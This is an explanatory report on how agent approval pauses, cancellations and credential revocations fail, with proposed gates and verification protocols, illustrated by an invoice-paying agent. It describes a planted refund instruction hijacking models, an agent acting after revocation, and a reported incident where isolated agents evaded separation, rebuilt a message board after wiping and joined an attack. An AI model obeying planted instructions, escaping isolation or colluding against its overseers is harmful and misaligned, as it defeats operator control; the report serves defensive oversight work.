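The pause failure occurs when a framework runs several branches of work at once. Suppose one branch of P's work requests approval for a payment from the head of accounts while a parallel branch sends it. The framework pauses only the branch waiting for approval. The other branch finishes within the same step, so the payment goes out before anyone can answer.

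Khan then ran 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph to see when this happens. All 577 effects that ran parallel to the approval request in the same step happened during the pause. None of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path happened during the pause, and neither did the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps. A LangGraph developer can therefore avoid the failure by placing each payment after its own approval on the same path.

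An agent can also repeat actions because of how its framework resumes. After a pause, LangGraph runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, as its documentation explains. If P's step pays invoice 318 and then asks for approval to pay invoice 319, P pays invoice 318 again once the approval arrives. The Microsoft, OpenAI and LlamaIndex frameworks avoid this by saving the completed work and restoring it on resume. Khan also reported a bug, reproduced by several other developers, in which LangGraph can repeat a finished step after a crash while saving its progress.

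Whether a cancellation stops a payment can depend on how the payment tool is written. Python can interrupt a tool written as asynchronous code, which regularly hands control back to the framework. It can't interrupt a tool that is waiting on a worker thread, so the thread still makes the payment even though the operator sees the session as cancelled. JavaScript can't interrupt either kind of work, and LangGraph.js failed to stop even purely asynchronous code.

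Timeouts fail in a similar way. If the agent retries after the false report, it can make a second payment. The OpenAI framework does not allow its own timeout on a tool it can't interrupt. CrewAI keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the work finishes. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no timeout of their own for a whole run, so Khan tested them with a time limit set in the surrounding program.

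Khan found 13 public reports of users running into some of these problems outside the tests: six about repetition on resume, five about parallel approval requests and two about cancellation. None describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Such a case would be easy to miss, because a person who clicks "reject" has little reason to check whether the action has already happened.

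### How often the pause failure happens

Khan next let live models choose the actions in LangGraph on three tasks that tended to provoke the failure. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 of 300 |

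The failure occurs only when the model requests the sensitive action and another tool in the same turn. Whenever a model did so, the action took effect, which was almost inevitable because Khan's workflow put the approval request and the action on parallel branches. The test therefore mainly measures how often these models make both requests in one turn, and newer models may do so more or less often. With GPT-4o, the failure also occurred in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

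Ordinary tasks rarely produced this pattern. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work for a shop and an airline. In 71 of them, the model requested an action that would need approval, but it never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time. However, in 9 of the 52 turns where GPT-4o requested an action that would need approval, it requested two or more changes together, so approving or rejecting one would not have held back the others.

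Grouping is much more likely when a job naturally calls for two actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such jobs, including deploying software and notifying the team, and it requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Paying an invoice and telling the supplier is a similar job. An attacker can also provoke the failure. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o produced the dangerous pattern in 95 of 100 runs and Claude in 7. Every refund requested this way went through during the pause. The low rate on τ-bench is therefore little reassurance to an operator who relies on approvals to stop fraudulent payments.

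### The comparison with Temporal

An operator might try to solve these problems with a durable-execution engine, which records each completed task so that work can survive a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, one such engine.

Khan shut down the worker, the program that carries out the tasks, and had a new one resume by replaying the whole history. Temporal read the completed task's result from its record instead of running the task again, so the effect happened only once.

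The other three tests had worse results. A parallel task took effect while the workflow waited for approval, although Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that the task would wait. A task could also take effect after the caller had received a timeout.

Whether cancellation stopped a task from committing its effect depended on heartbeats. In Temporal, a heartbeat is a signal from a running task to the server, whereas Deochake's heartbeats go from a parent to its children. Temporal's heartbeats are also the only documented way for a running task to receive a cancellation. A task that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing. The same task without heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Developers should therefore add heartbeats to long payment tasks, but heartbeats can't recall an instruction already sent to the bank.

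### A gate outside the framework

Khan proposes a fix called SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework. Each tool that changes something must get permission from SoundGate immediately before acting. The framework may still run its branches in the wrong order, but a tool that follows this rule can't act without permission.

A request to the gate has three parts. It names the run, which is Khan's term for one execution of an agent, such as session P. It gives a key that identifies the action, such as "pay invoice 318". It also states whether the action needs a person's approval. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

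1. If the operator has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the action. This is the fence.
2. If the gate has already released the same action in that run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, the gate refuses it, however often the tool asks again.
4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, the gate records the action and releases it.

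The hold prevents the pause failure as long as the developer has marked the payment itself as needing approval. The check for duplicates prevents repetition on resume, and the fence blocks tool actions after a cancellation. To stop a tool after a timeout, the surrounding program has to cancel the run as well. Cancelling a run also discards any actions on hold, so approving them later has no effect. Other work, such as looking up invoices, continues while a payment waits. An optional timer can reject the held payment if nobody answers within a set time.

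In the same 1,200 live runs, no action that had to pass through the gate took effect during the pause. Khan also showed that the gate blocked each framework's failures and could hold a parallel action in Temporal.

A key based on the invoice number stays the same when a framework repeats a step. If the framework instead creates a new identifier each time, the gate treats the repeat as a separate action and may release both. If two separate payments share a key, the gate rejects the second, but this error is at least visible.

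The gate also checks for duplicates only within a run. If a new session replaces P and tries to pay invoice 318 under its own run identifier, the gate treats this as a new payment. The operator could give every payment session the same run identifier, based on the mandate. The duplicate check and the fence would then cover all of them, but the gate could no longer cancel P alone.

A crash can cause the opposite problem. If P gets permission to pay but crashes before contacting the bank, the gate will refuse the retry as a duplicate even though nobody has paid. The operator again has to ask the bank before deciding what to do.

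### What the gate costs

A request from a Python program to a gate on the same machine takes about 53 microseconds, or roughly 0.03% of the duration of a 200-millisecond payment call. If a gate keeps its records only in memory, a crash erases the record of which payments it had released. Writing each decision to disk before answering prevents this but raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. In Khan's tests, a gate working this way handled up to about 12,000 requests a second, far more than P's two payments a minute. Keeping copies of the gate's records on several machines adds more delay if the machines are far apart. With a simulated round trip of 10 milliseconds between them, a request took 21.5 milliseconds.

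Khan also compared 20 τ-bench tasks with and without the gate. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent tried to make, adding about a millisecond to each, while a typical task took 37 or 38 seconds. The agent's score differed on eight tasks, and on three of those it was higher with the gate. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. That is plausible because the gate released every change, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect of the gate on success.

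The gate can also fail. A tool that can't reach it must refuse to act, so supplier payments stop whenever the gate is down. This is usually the right choice for payments, because a company can recover more easily from a late payment than from an unauthorised one.

Connecting a tool to the gate takes little code, but finding every tool that needs connecting is harder. Khan's wrapper, which asks the gate for permission, was 22 lines long in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and the frameworks needed no changes.

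### Every effect must pass through the gate

The protection applies only to actions that go through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a payment tool to the gate, that tool can run unchecked, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Khan's stronger solution uses the operating system to restrict where a tool's process can connect. On Linux, the operator can allow the process to connect only to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with a network error instead of making a payment. Khan tested this with all five Python frameworks. The restriction doesn't cover shared files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine, which need separate controls.

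If a tool's process can connect only to the gate's machine, a program on that machine has to contact the bank. This arrangement can also close a gap that Khan's gate leaves. Suppose P's tool gets permission at 13:59:59 but, after a delay on its own machine, contacts the bank at 14:00:05. Khan's gate can't take back the permission, so the payment goes through five seconds after the revocation.

In Zhan and colleagues' design, agents never hold the credentials for the devices they control. A gateway performs each action for them and checks the agent's authority again at that moment. During the check, the gateway holds a lock that lets only one operation proceed at a time, and stop commands need the same lock. If the stop command gets the lock first, the gateway refuses the action. If the action gets it first, the gateway records the action before performing it, so the operator can see which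 actions came before the stop.

The stop command still has to arrive in time. Zhan and colleagues count on a command to prevent an effect only if

*t* + *β* + *L* < *d*,

where *t* is the current time, *β* is an allowance for planning, *L* is the expected delay before the command takes effect and *d* is the earliest time at which the effect could happen. They used 50 milliseconds for *β* and 400 for *L*. With those values, a command to stop the 17:00 payments would have to leave before 16:59:59.55. But at the busiest location in their tests, about one command in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or more. Their method therefore begins by holding more actions than may be necessary. Once every location has confirmed the stop, it releases the holds it no longer needs.

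## Confirming that a revocation took effect

The head of accounts revokes the invoice mandate at 14:00, and a moment later the screen displays "revoked". This may mean only that the issuing service has changed its own record or sent a message to the gateways. Agent P can still pay invoices until the gateways or the payment service act on the change.

Standards and product documentation allow for this delay. RFC 7009 says a revoked token becomes invalid immediately, but acknowledges that some servers may accept it for a while longer. Microsoft sends revocation notices to its email, document and chat services. It aims for them to work in near real time but warns that they can take up to 15 minutes. Because it relies on these notices, Microsoft lets access tokens in sessions that use them last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour. If a notice went missing, an agent working under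 a user's login might keep its access for more than a day.

### Deleted keys that still work

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured one such delay. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. During that time, Google's console hid the key and displayed a message that nobody could use it. At P's rate of two payments a minute, a 23-minute delay would allow 46 payments.

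The keys stopped working unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Over the whole period, the success rate also varied by location, at about 49% for requests from machines in the United States and Europe and 22% for those from Singapore.

A single refused test request is weak evidence that a key has stopped working, because the next request may reach a server that still accepts it. If each request independently has a 22% chance of success, an operator who sends five will see all five refused 29% of the time.

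Google first closed Leon's report without a fix, then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may have changed since. Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after being revoked. Service account keys took about 5 seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key took about a minute. An operator should measure the delay for each type of credential an agent uses.

### Six stages from the order to the result

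Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They assume that a receiver sits between the issuing service and the gateways, accepts each signed notice, and passes it to the receiver's assigned gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuing service has recorded the revocation | The mandate's status at 14:00 |
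| C1 | The service has queued a signed notice in lasting storage | An entry in its outgoing queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | A success code |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | An entry in the receiver's database |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal | A receipt from each gateway, with the time |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has taken place during a stated period | The bank's list of payments |

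They count a revocation as complete only if

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every *g* in *G*(*e*), C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*),

where *e* is the authority that the operator has revoked, *W* is the period of observation and *G*(*e*) is the set of gateways that might accept requests under that authority.

The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they only track the notice on its way. Evidence for C5 must come from the place where the effect would happen. A gateway's own log isn't enough, because a faulty gateway could record a refusal and still let the payment through.

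Even a complete result covers only the gateways on the register and the stated period. A gateway missing from the register could keep admitting payments without changing the result.

### What the first four stages leave open

Liu and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only C0 to C3 can't tell whether a revocation has worked, because two different outcomes can look the same to that observer. In the first case, the issuing service records the revocation, the receiver acknowledges the notice, stores it and passes it on, and every gateway refuses P's requests. The second case is the same until just after the receiver stores the notice, when the link between the receiver and one gateway breaks. That gateway still holds the old permission and admits a payment.

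The evidence up to C3 is identical whether or not the link has broken, so the observer has to give the same answer in both cases. "Complete" would be wrong if the link has broken, and "not complete" would be wrong if it hasn't.

The proof assumes that a link can break without anyone noticing. It doesn't apply if the system guarantees delivery within a fixed time, or if gateways refuse requests whenever they lose contact, as they do with Deochake's heartbeats. An operator with such a system can use the elapsed time to work out when the refusals must have begun.

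### An experiment with one broken link

Liu and colleagues then reproduced the broken link on 16 machines in one Amazon cloud region. Two machines were receivers, A and B, and eight were gateways, four for each receiver. The other six ran the issuing service, its database, two services where effects could happen, a program that sent the calls, and a program that caused the fault. The issuing service was Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, and its notices followed the CAEP standard.

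Liu and colleagues tested with 225 calls taken from earlier agent runs on MCPMark, a benchmark of tool use. They replaced each original change with a harmless one, either writing a file or adding a database row, and counted effects by inspecting the files and rows directly.

They created the fault by blocking only the traffic from receiver B to the gateways' control addresses. B could still receive notices, and the gateways could still receive calls and carry them out. Each of the experiment's 30 blocks included a revocation with everything working, one with the fault, and one after they removed the fault.

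| Condition | Receiver B | Calls that took effect, in every block |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stored the notice; four gateway receipts | 0 of 225 |
| Link broken | Stored the notice; no gateway receipts | 112 of 225 |
| Link repaired | Stored the notice; four gateway receipts | 0 of 225 |

The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to B's gateways. A second set of 16 machines gave the same counts in all 30 blocks, as expected, because the layout fixed the number in advance. The 49.78% does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment shows that a working login server can get a success code from a receiver while half the gateways admit every call. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern after replacing the gateways' decision software with Open Policy Agent, a separate open-source product.

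Keycloak can push notices to a receiver or let the receiver fetch them, and both methods worked when the rest of the path worked. But once B had acknowledged a pushed notice, Keycloak treated it as delivered and no longer offered it for fetching. Missing gateway receipts should therefore trigger the repair, because nothing prompts the sender to try again.

### The same fault with a live agent

Replaying a list of calls can't show how an agent reacts when a gateway refuses it, so Liu and colleagues ran the MCPMark agent on ten tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. They revoked the agent's access after its first tool call finished but before it received the result. They ran each task twice with working gateways and twice with the broken link.

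| | Gateways working | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all admitted |
| Effects after the revocation | 0 | 145 |

The agent usually gave up soon after a refusal, which explains much of the difference in the number of calls. A more capable agent might try more ways around a refusal. The agent also succeeded in only 4 of the study's 60 runs, so these actions mostly came from an agent that was failing at its task. Even so, its mistakes changed files and databases after the operator had withdrawn its access.

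Two of the predictions that Liu and colleagues had fixed in advance failed. They had expected a combination of direct notices and independent repair to use no more than 8.1 messages per gateway. Independent repair lets a gateway get a missed notice from another gateway or from a shared log. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways, the combination used 8.001 messages per gateway when a fifth of the direct notices were missing, but 9.501 when half were missing. Even then, it let through 1.663 wrongly admitted calls per gateway, compared with 50.549 for gateways that checked a log every ten seconds. An operator who can handle the extra messages might reasonably choose the combination anyway.

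They also predicted that a risk-based schedule would reduce two measures of harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. On traces from 204 benchmark runs, the risk-based schedule did slightly worse, though the differences were uncertain. There is therefore no good evidence for prioritizing the riskiest gateways.

### What a monitor should report

Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor that replaces "revoked" with four possible results: complete within the stated limits, partly enforced, uncertain for lack of evidence, or violated. The operator has to specify the gateways, the expected calls and the observation period beforehand. A violation stays on record even if the missing revocation receipt arrives later. For example, if a gateway admits a payment at 14:03 and confirms the revocation at 14:05, the payment still counts as a violation.

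Only one of eight prepared cases was a true completion. A rule that accepted C3 as proof wrongly reported success in the other seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt was wrong in five, because it ignored effects that had already happened and observation periods that were still open. The full monitor made no errors. The same people designed the cases and the monitor, so the test is better for explaining how the rules differ than for predicting error rates.

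### Work that has already left the session

The gateway receipts don't cover work that passed a gateway before the revocation. The queued message in Zhu and Wang's example survived a cancelled task, a revoked token and an ended process, and P's payments scheduled for 17:00 could survive a revocation in the same way.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original source of authority, here the invoice mandate. It is quiescent when no further effect can commit under it and the operator has a record of every relevant effect that committed before the fences were in place. Other mandates can remain active. The protocol has five steps:

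1. A central ledger retires the current version of the mandate. This is the cut. In the same transaction, the ledger freezes a list of the services involved and of the messages already sent between them under the mandate.
2. Each service that can commit an effect installs a fence. Its own log then determines whether an effect came before or after the fence, so nobody has to compare clocks between services.
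3. Each service accounts for the jobs, credentials, timers and reservations that depend on the mandate. It may have ended them, blocked their effects, recorded a commitment made before the fence, or re-bound them to another mandate. Anything else is still open or unknown.
4. Each service signs a statement of what it found, covering events up to a stated point in its log.
5. A separate verifier checks that the statements refer to the same cut, that no service is missing, and that every message on the frozen list has one final outcome.

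The last check catches a message that no service would report by itself. Suppose the invoice system has sent a payment job and the payment service hasn't yet received it. Both can truthfully report that they hold no open work. The verifier therefore requires

messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages accounted for,

and compares their identifiers one by one. A simple count could match by accident if one message went missing and the system counted another twice. The final outcome of a message can be acceptance into a known job, refusal by a fence, or expiry under an enforced deadline. If the payment service has accepted the 17:00 payments, the operator still has to account for them as jobs.

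Actions can still commit between the cut and the fences. If the mandate ends at 14:00:00 and the payment service installs its fence at 14:00:05, a payment can commit at 14:00:03. The protocol permits this but requires a receipt that identifies the payment and shows that it committed before the fence. A mandate can therefore be quiescent even though money left the company after the revocation.

### Three verdicts

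The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Operator's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete and nothing can still commit under the mandate | The payment service has blocked the 17:00 payments and accounted for all earlier ones | Rely on the result, and recover any money already paid |
| Not quiescent | The verifier has found something that can still act, or an effect that should not have happened | The 17:00 payments are still open | Close or fence it |
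| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The supplier's platform does not reveal what D has queued | Get the evidence or isolate the service |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If one service does not respond and another reports an open payment, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the operator knows where to act. Waiting does not turn either unfavourable verdict into a favourable one.

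Some services will never provide enough evidence to show whether a revocation took effect. If a supplier's platform has no list of jobs and no fence, it looks the same from outside whether or not it holds a delayed action. Zhu and Wang prove that an observer in this position can't be right in both cases, by much the same reasoning as Liu and colleagues use for the broken link. The verdict has to remain "indeterminate". An operator who needs a definite answer should check whether the platform has a job list or a fence before delegating work to it.

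The protocol's conclusion covers more than C5, which applies to a fixed period, because a permanent fence also excludes later effects. This holds only if the list of services is complete and every route to an effect passes through a fence. If someone has overlooked a direct connection to the bank, the verifier could report "quiescent" while payments continue. Checking the bank's list of payments would reveal the mistake, so it is worth doing even after a "quiescent" report.

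### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a ledger stored in a file and a separate worker program. In the main comparison, the worker had already scheduled an effect when the test program sent it a cancel command. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway.

| Controls used | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
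| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

Only the cut combined with a fence stopped the late effect. The combination also worked when the ledger restarted, and when a program that had opened the ledger before the cut tried to act on its outdated copy. Zhu and Wang did not test a fence alone. It might have stopped the late effect, but the issuing service could still have granted new authority under the mandate.

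The remaining cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and work with another valid mandate. All 17 gave the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide an error.

The test used no outside provider, network requests or payments, and its effects were harmless entries in a local file. The test therefore supports the logic of the protocol, but gives no evidence that a bank, an agent platform or a queueing service can supply the statements that the verifier needs. The comparison with token revocation and process exit is based on argument, because Zhu and Wang did not test either separately.

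### When a gateway cannot be reached

If one of P's gateways loses contact at 13:59 and the revocation can't reach it, the operator can wait for P's credentials to expire or rely on the gateway to refuse requests by default. A fence at the payment service would still block the payments if the operator can reach that service.

Waiting for expiry lets legitimate work continue, but P can still make payments until then. Parakhin's limit on actions applies to each token separately, so an agent with three such tokens could use up the limit on each.

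Expiry is also incomplete evidence that a revocation took effect. Zhu and Wang accept it only if the service has a trustworthy clock, a known maximum clock error, and control over any credentials or work derived from the expired credential. P's token may expire at 14:12 without affecting the payments scheduled for 17:00, because the payment service accepted them while the token was valid.

Refusal by default means a gateway rejects requests when it can't check whether the mandate is still in force. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for its two highest levels of assurance. If the prototype can't get the current revocation number, it treats the number on the agent's certificate as out of date and rejects the request. This prevents an attacker from using an old certificate by cutting the broker off from the current number.

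The operator has to set this up before losing contact, but then knows the latest time by which a revocation will take effect. Suppose a gateway may rely on a saved copy of the mandate's status for 60 seconds. If its last successful check was at 13:59:40, it will refuse P's payments by 14:00:40, give or take its clock error. The operator can rely on that time without a receipt, as long as earlier tests have shown that the gateway follows the rule.

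Blocking agents when their status can't be checked also interrupts legitimate work. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, checking the status of every request and refusing on error reduced availability by a fifth when a fifth of the paths had failed. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design that blocks every action once contact has been lost for longer than a set period, acknowledges that an attacker who can keep the network down can halt all the agents in the affected area. It recommends backup routes to the checking service and copies of the service in other locations.

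The rule need not cover everything an agent does. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) requires refusal only for high-consequence actions. For the invoice mandate, the rule would apply to P's payments but not to R's reading of invoices. The paper also requires a time limit on saved revocation records and a log of which version the broker used for each decision. Once contact is restored, the operator can search the log for decisions based on an outdated version.

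### Notifying the bank

The company may also be responsible for actions that its systems no longer authorise. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but at common law a third party may still rely on its apparent authority. A company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. If P sends the bank an instruction at 14:01 and the bank doesn't know about the revocation, the company may have to bear the cost.

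The head of accounts should therefore directly notify the bank and any supplier that deals with D, and record when each received the notice. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends logging the time a revocation reached each counterparty's checkpoint and every refusal that followed. Such a log limits the period in dispute, and a contract can settle in advance who pays for losses during that period.

### Checks for the invoice mandate

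Suppose sessions under the invoice mandate and its child mandate can act through three gateways, two in front of the payment service and one in front of the email system. Before any emergency, the operator creates a test session under each mandate. One may send a one-cent payment to the company's own account, and the other may email the accounts department, so a test request that gets through after the revocation does no harm.

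The observation period has to run past 8:00 the next morning. A check that ended at 15:00 would miss both the 17:00 payments and the timer that starts a new payment session.

| Time | Check | Result that supports the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Look up both mandates at the issuing service and try to renew the test credentials | Both mandates are revoked and the renewals fail |
| 14:01 | Collect receipts from all three gateways | Each receipt names the gateway, the mandate and the time of the change |
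| 14:01 to 14:30 | Send repeated test requests through every gateway | The gateway itself refuses every request |
| 14:05 | Get the payment service's fence record and its list of earlier payments | The fence is active, and every payment that committed before it has a receipt |
| 14:10 | Compare that list with the bank's, using a separate read-only credential | The bank has no payment that is missing from the list |
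| 14:15 | Have L post one closing entry and attempt one invoice payment entry | The closing entry succeeds and the invoice entry fails |
| After 17:00 | Check the bank's list again | None of the queued payments has gone out |
| After 8:00 | Check for new sessions and credentials | The timer has started nothing under the mandate |

The source of each refusal matters in the 14:01 test, because a gateway that admits the one-cent payment is out of date and needs repair, even if the fence then blocks the payment and no money moves. The test should last at least as long as the longest known delay for the credentials involved.

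If the email gateway sends no receipt, the verdict is "indeterminate", and the operator can disconnect the gateway from the email system until it responds. If a payment from the 17:00 queue appears on the bank's list, the verdict is "not quiescent". The operator should ask the bank to block further payments from that account while someone traces how the payment instruction got past the fence.

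## Choosing what to stop and whether to wait

So far, the head of accounts has revoked the invoice mandate at 14:00 regardless of what the sessions were doing. Waiting 30 seconds might have saved hours of checking with the bank if P was halfway through a payment, but it might have cost the company another payment if a thief was directing P. The operator also has to decide how much to stop, because a fault in one session may already have reached others.

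### What an abrupt stop leaves behind

Stopping P at a breakpoint avoids the problems that can arise when the operator cuts it off during a payment. If P is cut off while paying invoice 318, it may have reserved the money without releasing it, or marked the invoice as paid without posting the entry to the ledger. If the bank's reply was still on its way, a replacement session may pay the invoice again.

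Software engineers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1990, Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee asked when it is safe to replace one component of a distributed system while the rest keeps running. They called the required state quiescence. Zhu and Wang later applied the same word to a whole mandate, but for Kramer and Magee it described a single component that meets four conditions:

- It is not in the middle of a transaction that it started.
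- It will not start any new transactions.
- It is not doing work for a transaction that another component started.
- No other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it.

P meets the first two conditions when it has no payment awaiting a result and will not begin another. The other two depend on R, which keeps sending P matched invoices. To make P quiescent, the operator must also stop R from sending it work, so even a careful replacement can interrupt components other than the one being replaced.

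Java's old Thread.stop command shows what can go wrong without such conditions. A Java program can run several threads, or strands of work, at once. A thread locks an object while changing it so that other threads don't see a half-finished change. Thread.stop ended a thread immediately and released all its locks. As OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains, other threads could then read objects that the stopped thread had left in an inconsistent state. The resulting errors could be subtle, and the user got no warning because the thread died silently. A forced stop can also leak critical resources if the thread never gets to clean up, according to the coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University.

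Java's developers advised against the command in 1998. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, they disabled it in version 20 and finally removed it in version 26, decades after that advice. An operator who ends P's process takes a similar risk with the ledger and the supplier records, which L and R will keep reading.

### Software built to crash

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes building internet systems from components that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. When a component crashes, the system automatically retries its work, so users don't notice.

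Because nobody can build a system that never crashes, they conclude that software must be at least as ready for a crash as for a clean shutdown (quoted in Tilkov's 2004 blog post, *Crash-Only Software*). They then ask why anyone should maintain a separate shutdown procedure once software is that ready. Power cuts and network failures will sooner or later interrupt P in the middle of a payment, whatever the operator's policy on waiting, so the company needs a way to recover from half-finished payments.

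This is a good argument for preparing for abrupt stops, but they can still cause problems. Retrying an interrupted invoice read is harmless, but retrying a payment is safe only if something outside the session can recognise the repeat, as Khan's gate does, or if somebody first asks the bank what happened. Until every payment tool is protected against repeats, stopping P in the middle of a payment will create work that a short wait would avoid. Better recovery makes abrupt stops less disruptive, which weakens the case for waiting.

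If operators always wait for a breakpoint, they run the recovery procedure only in emergencies, when a mistake does the most harm. They can practise it by occasionally killing a test session in the middle of a one-cent payment and checking that the replacement session neither loses nor repeats the payment.

### The power to stop at any time

An operator should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point, using controls the agent can't tamper with. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should always have an authorised person able to stop a model mid-task. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call for standard ways to stop either a single action or an agent's whole run. They add that automated safety systems may need some of this power because they can react faster than people.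 P could make ten payments in the five minutes it takes someone to read an alert and find the right screen.

An incident in July 2026 shows why early warnings are difficult to judge. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent at the time and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

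Waiting for a convenient moment would have been a poor response to the first warning, because the operators didn't yet know what they were dealing with. But stopping the running agents faster would not have been enough, because the next group could still have used the same route to communicate.

The operator needs a control that can stop an agent at any time, even in the middle of a payment. The operator can still make a habit of waiting for the payment to finish when the risk of waiting is low. If the operator can only ask P to stop at its next breakpoint, there is no way to stop a session that never reaches one.

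Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". For P, a safe state would be one in which no further payments can go out and the company has a record of any payment whose outcome is unknown. The wording doesn't require an operator to let P finish its batch first.

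The requirement covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays approved supplier invoices would not normally be one of them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists. Operators of high-risk systems should therefore check which date is in force.

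### Weighing the wait against the clean-up

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Waiting for a breakpoint is cheaper on average than cutting the session off now if

*p* × *h* × *w* < *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the session is compromised, *h* is the harm a compromised session would do per minute, *w* is the wait in minutes and *c* is the cost of cleaning up after an abrupt stop.

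Suppose P's payments average €1,000 and cutting P off in the middle of one costs €400 (*c*) in staff time, mostly spent finding out what P had paid. At two payments a minute, a thief in control of P could steal €2,000 a minute (*h*). The two choices cost the same when the wait is *c* / (*p* × *h*) minutes.

| Chance that P is compromised | Wait at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 minutes |
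| 2% | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 2 minutes |
| 40% | 30 seconds |
| 100% | 12 seconds |

A 10-minute wait therefore makes sense only if the chance of compromise is below 2%, while a half-minute wait makes sense up to 40%. P takes 10 minutes to pay a batch of 20 invoices and half a minute to pay one. If the developer puts a breakpoint after every invoice instead of every batch, the operator can wait in many more cases.

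The operator has to estimate *p* and *h* from whatever prompted the decision. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports two cases from Bhakti Pitre, who runs AI security products at the software company ServiceNow. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. An agent with permission to give 10% discounts that starts giving 100%, because someone has planted instructions in its input, needs an immediate stop. ServiceNow sells tools for making this distinction, but the calculation supports it, because the first agent appears to be doing little harm per minute, while the second is almost certainly compromised and is losing money with every sale.

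A slow response from the payment service would be a reason to investigate, while a payment to a bank account that appeared in the supplier's record an hour ago would be a reason to cut P off immediately. If the head of accounts is ending the mandate because the company has changed payment provider, *p* is close to zero, and letting P finish the current invoice adds almost no risk.

### Where the calculation can mislead

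The largest uncertainty is usually in *p*, the chance that a particular alert means a compromised session. Few companies have records from which to estimate it, and raising the estimate from 1% to 10% cuts the acceptable wait from 20 minutes to 2. If the operator can only say that *p* is somewhere between 1% and 20%, it is safer to use 20%, which limits the wait to one minute.

The estimate of *h* assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a thief might send €300,000 with the first available request. The operator should therefore calculate *h* from the largest payments and the highest rate that the gateway allows, since P's normal behaviour is a poor guide to what a hijacked session will do. An operator may also reasonably cut P off to avoid a small chance of a loss that the company could not survive or reverse, even when waiting would be cheaper on average. The same applies when the harm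 falls on other people, as when a session leaks suppliers' personal data.

The basic formula also assumes that a wait always avoids the clean-up. If P turns out to be compromised, staff will have to check its payments whenever it stops, so the wait saves €400 only when P is healthy. The condition then becomes

*p* × *h* × *w* < (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This hardly affects the 10-minute case, where the limit remains just under 2%. It lowers the limit for the half-minute wait from 40% to about 29%.

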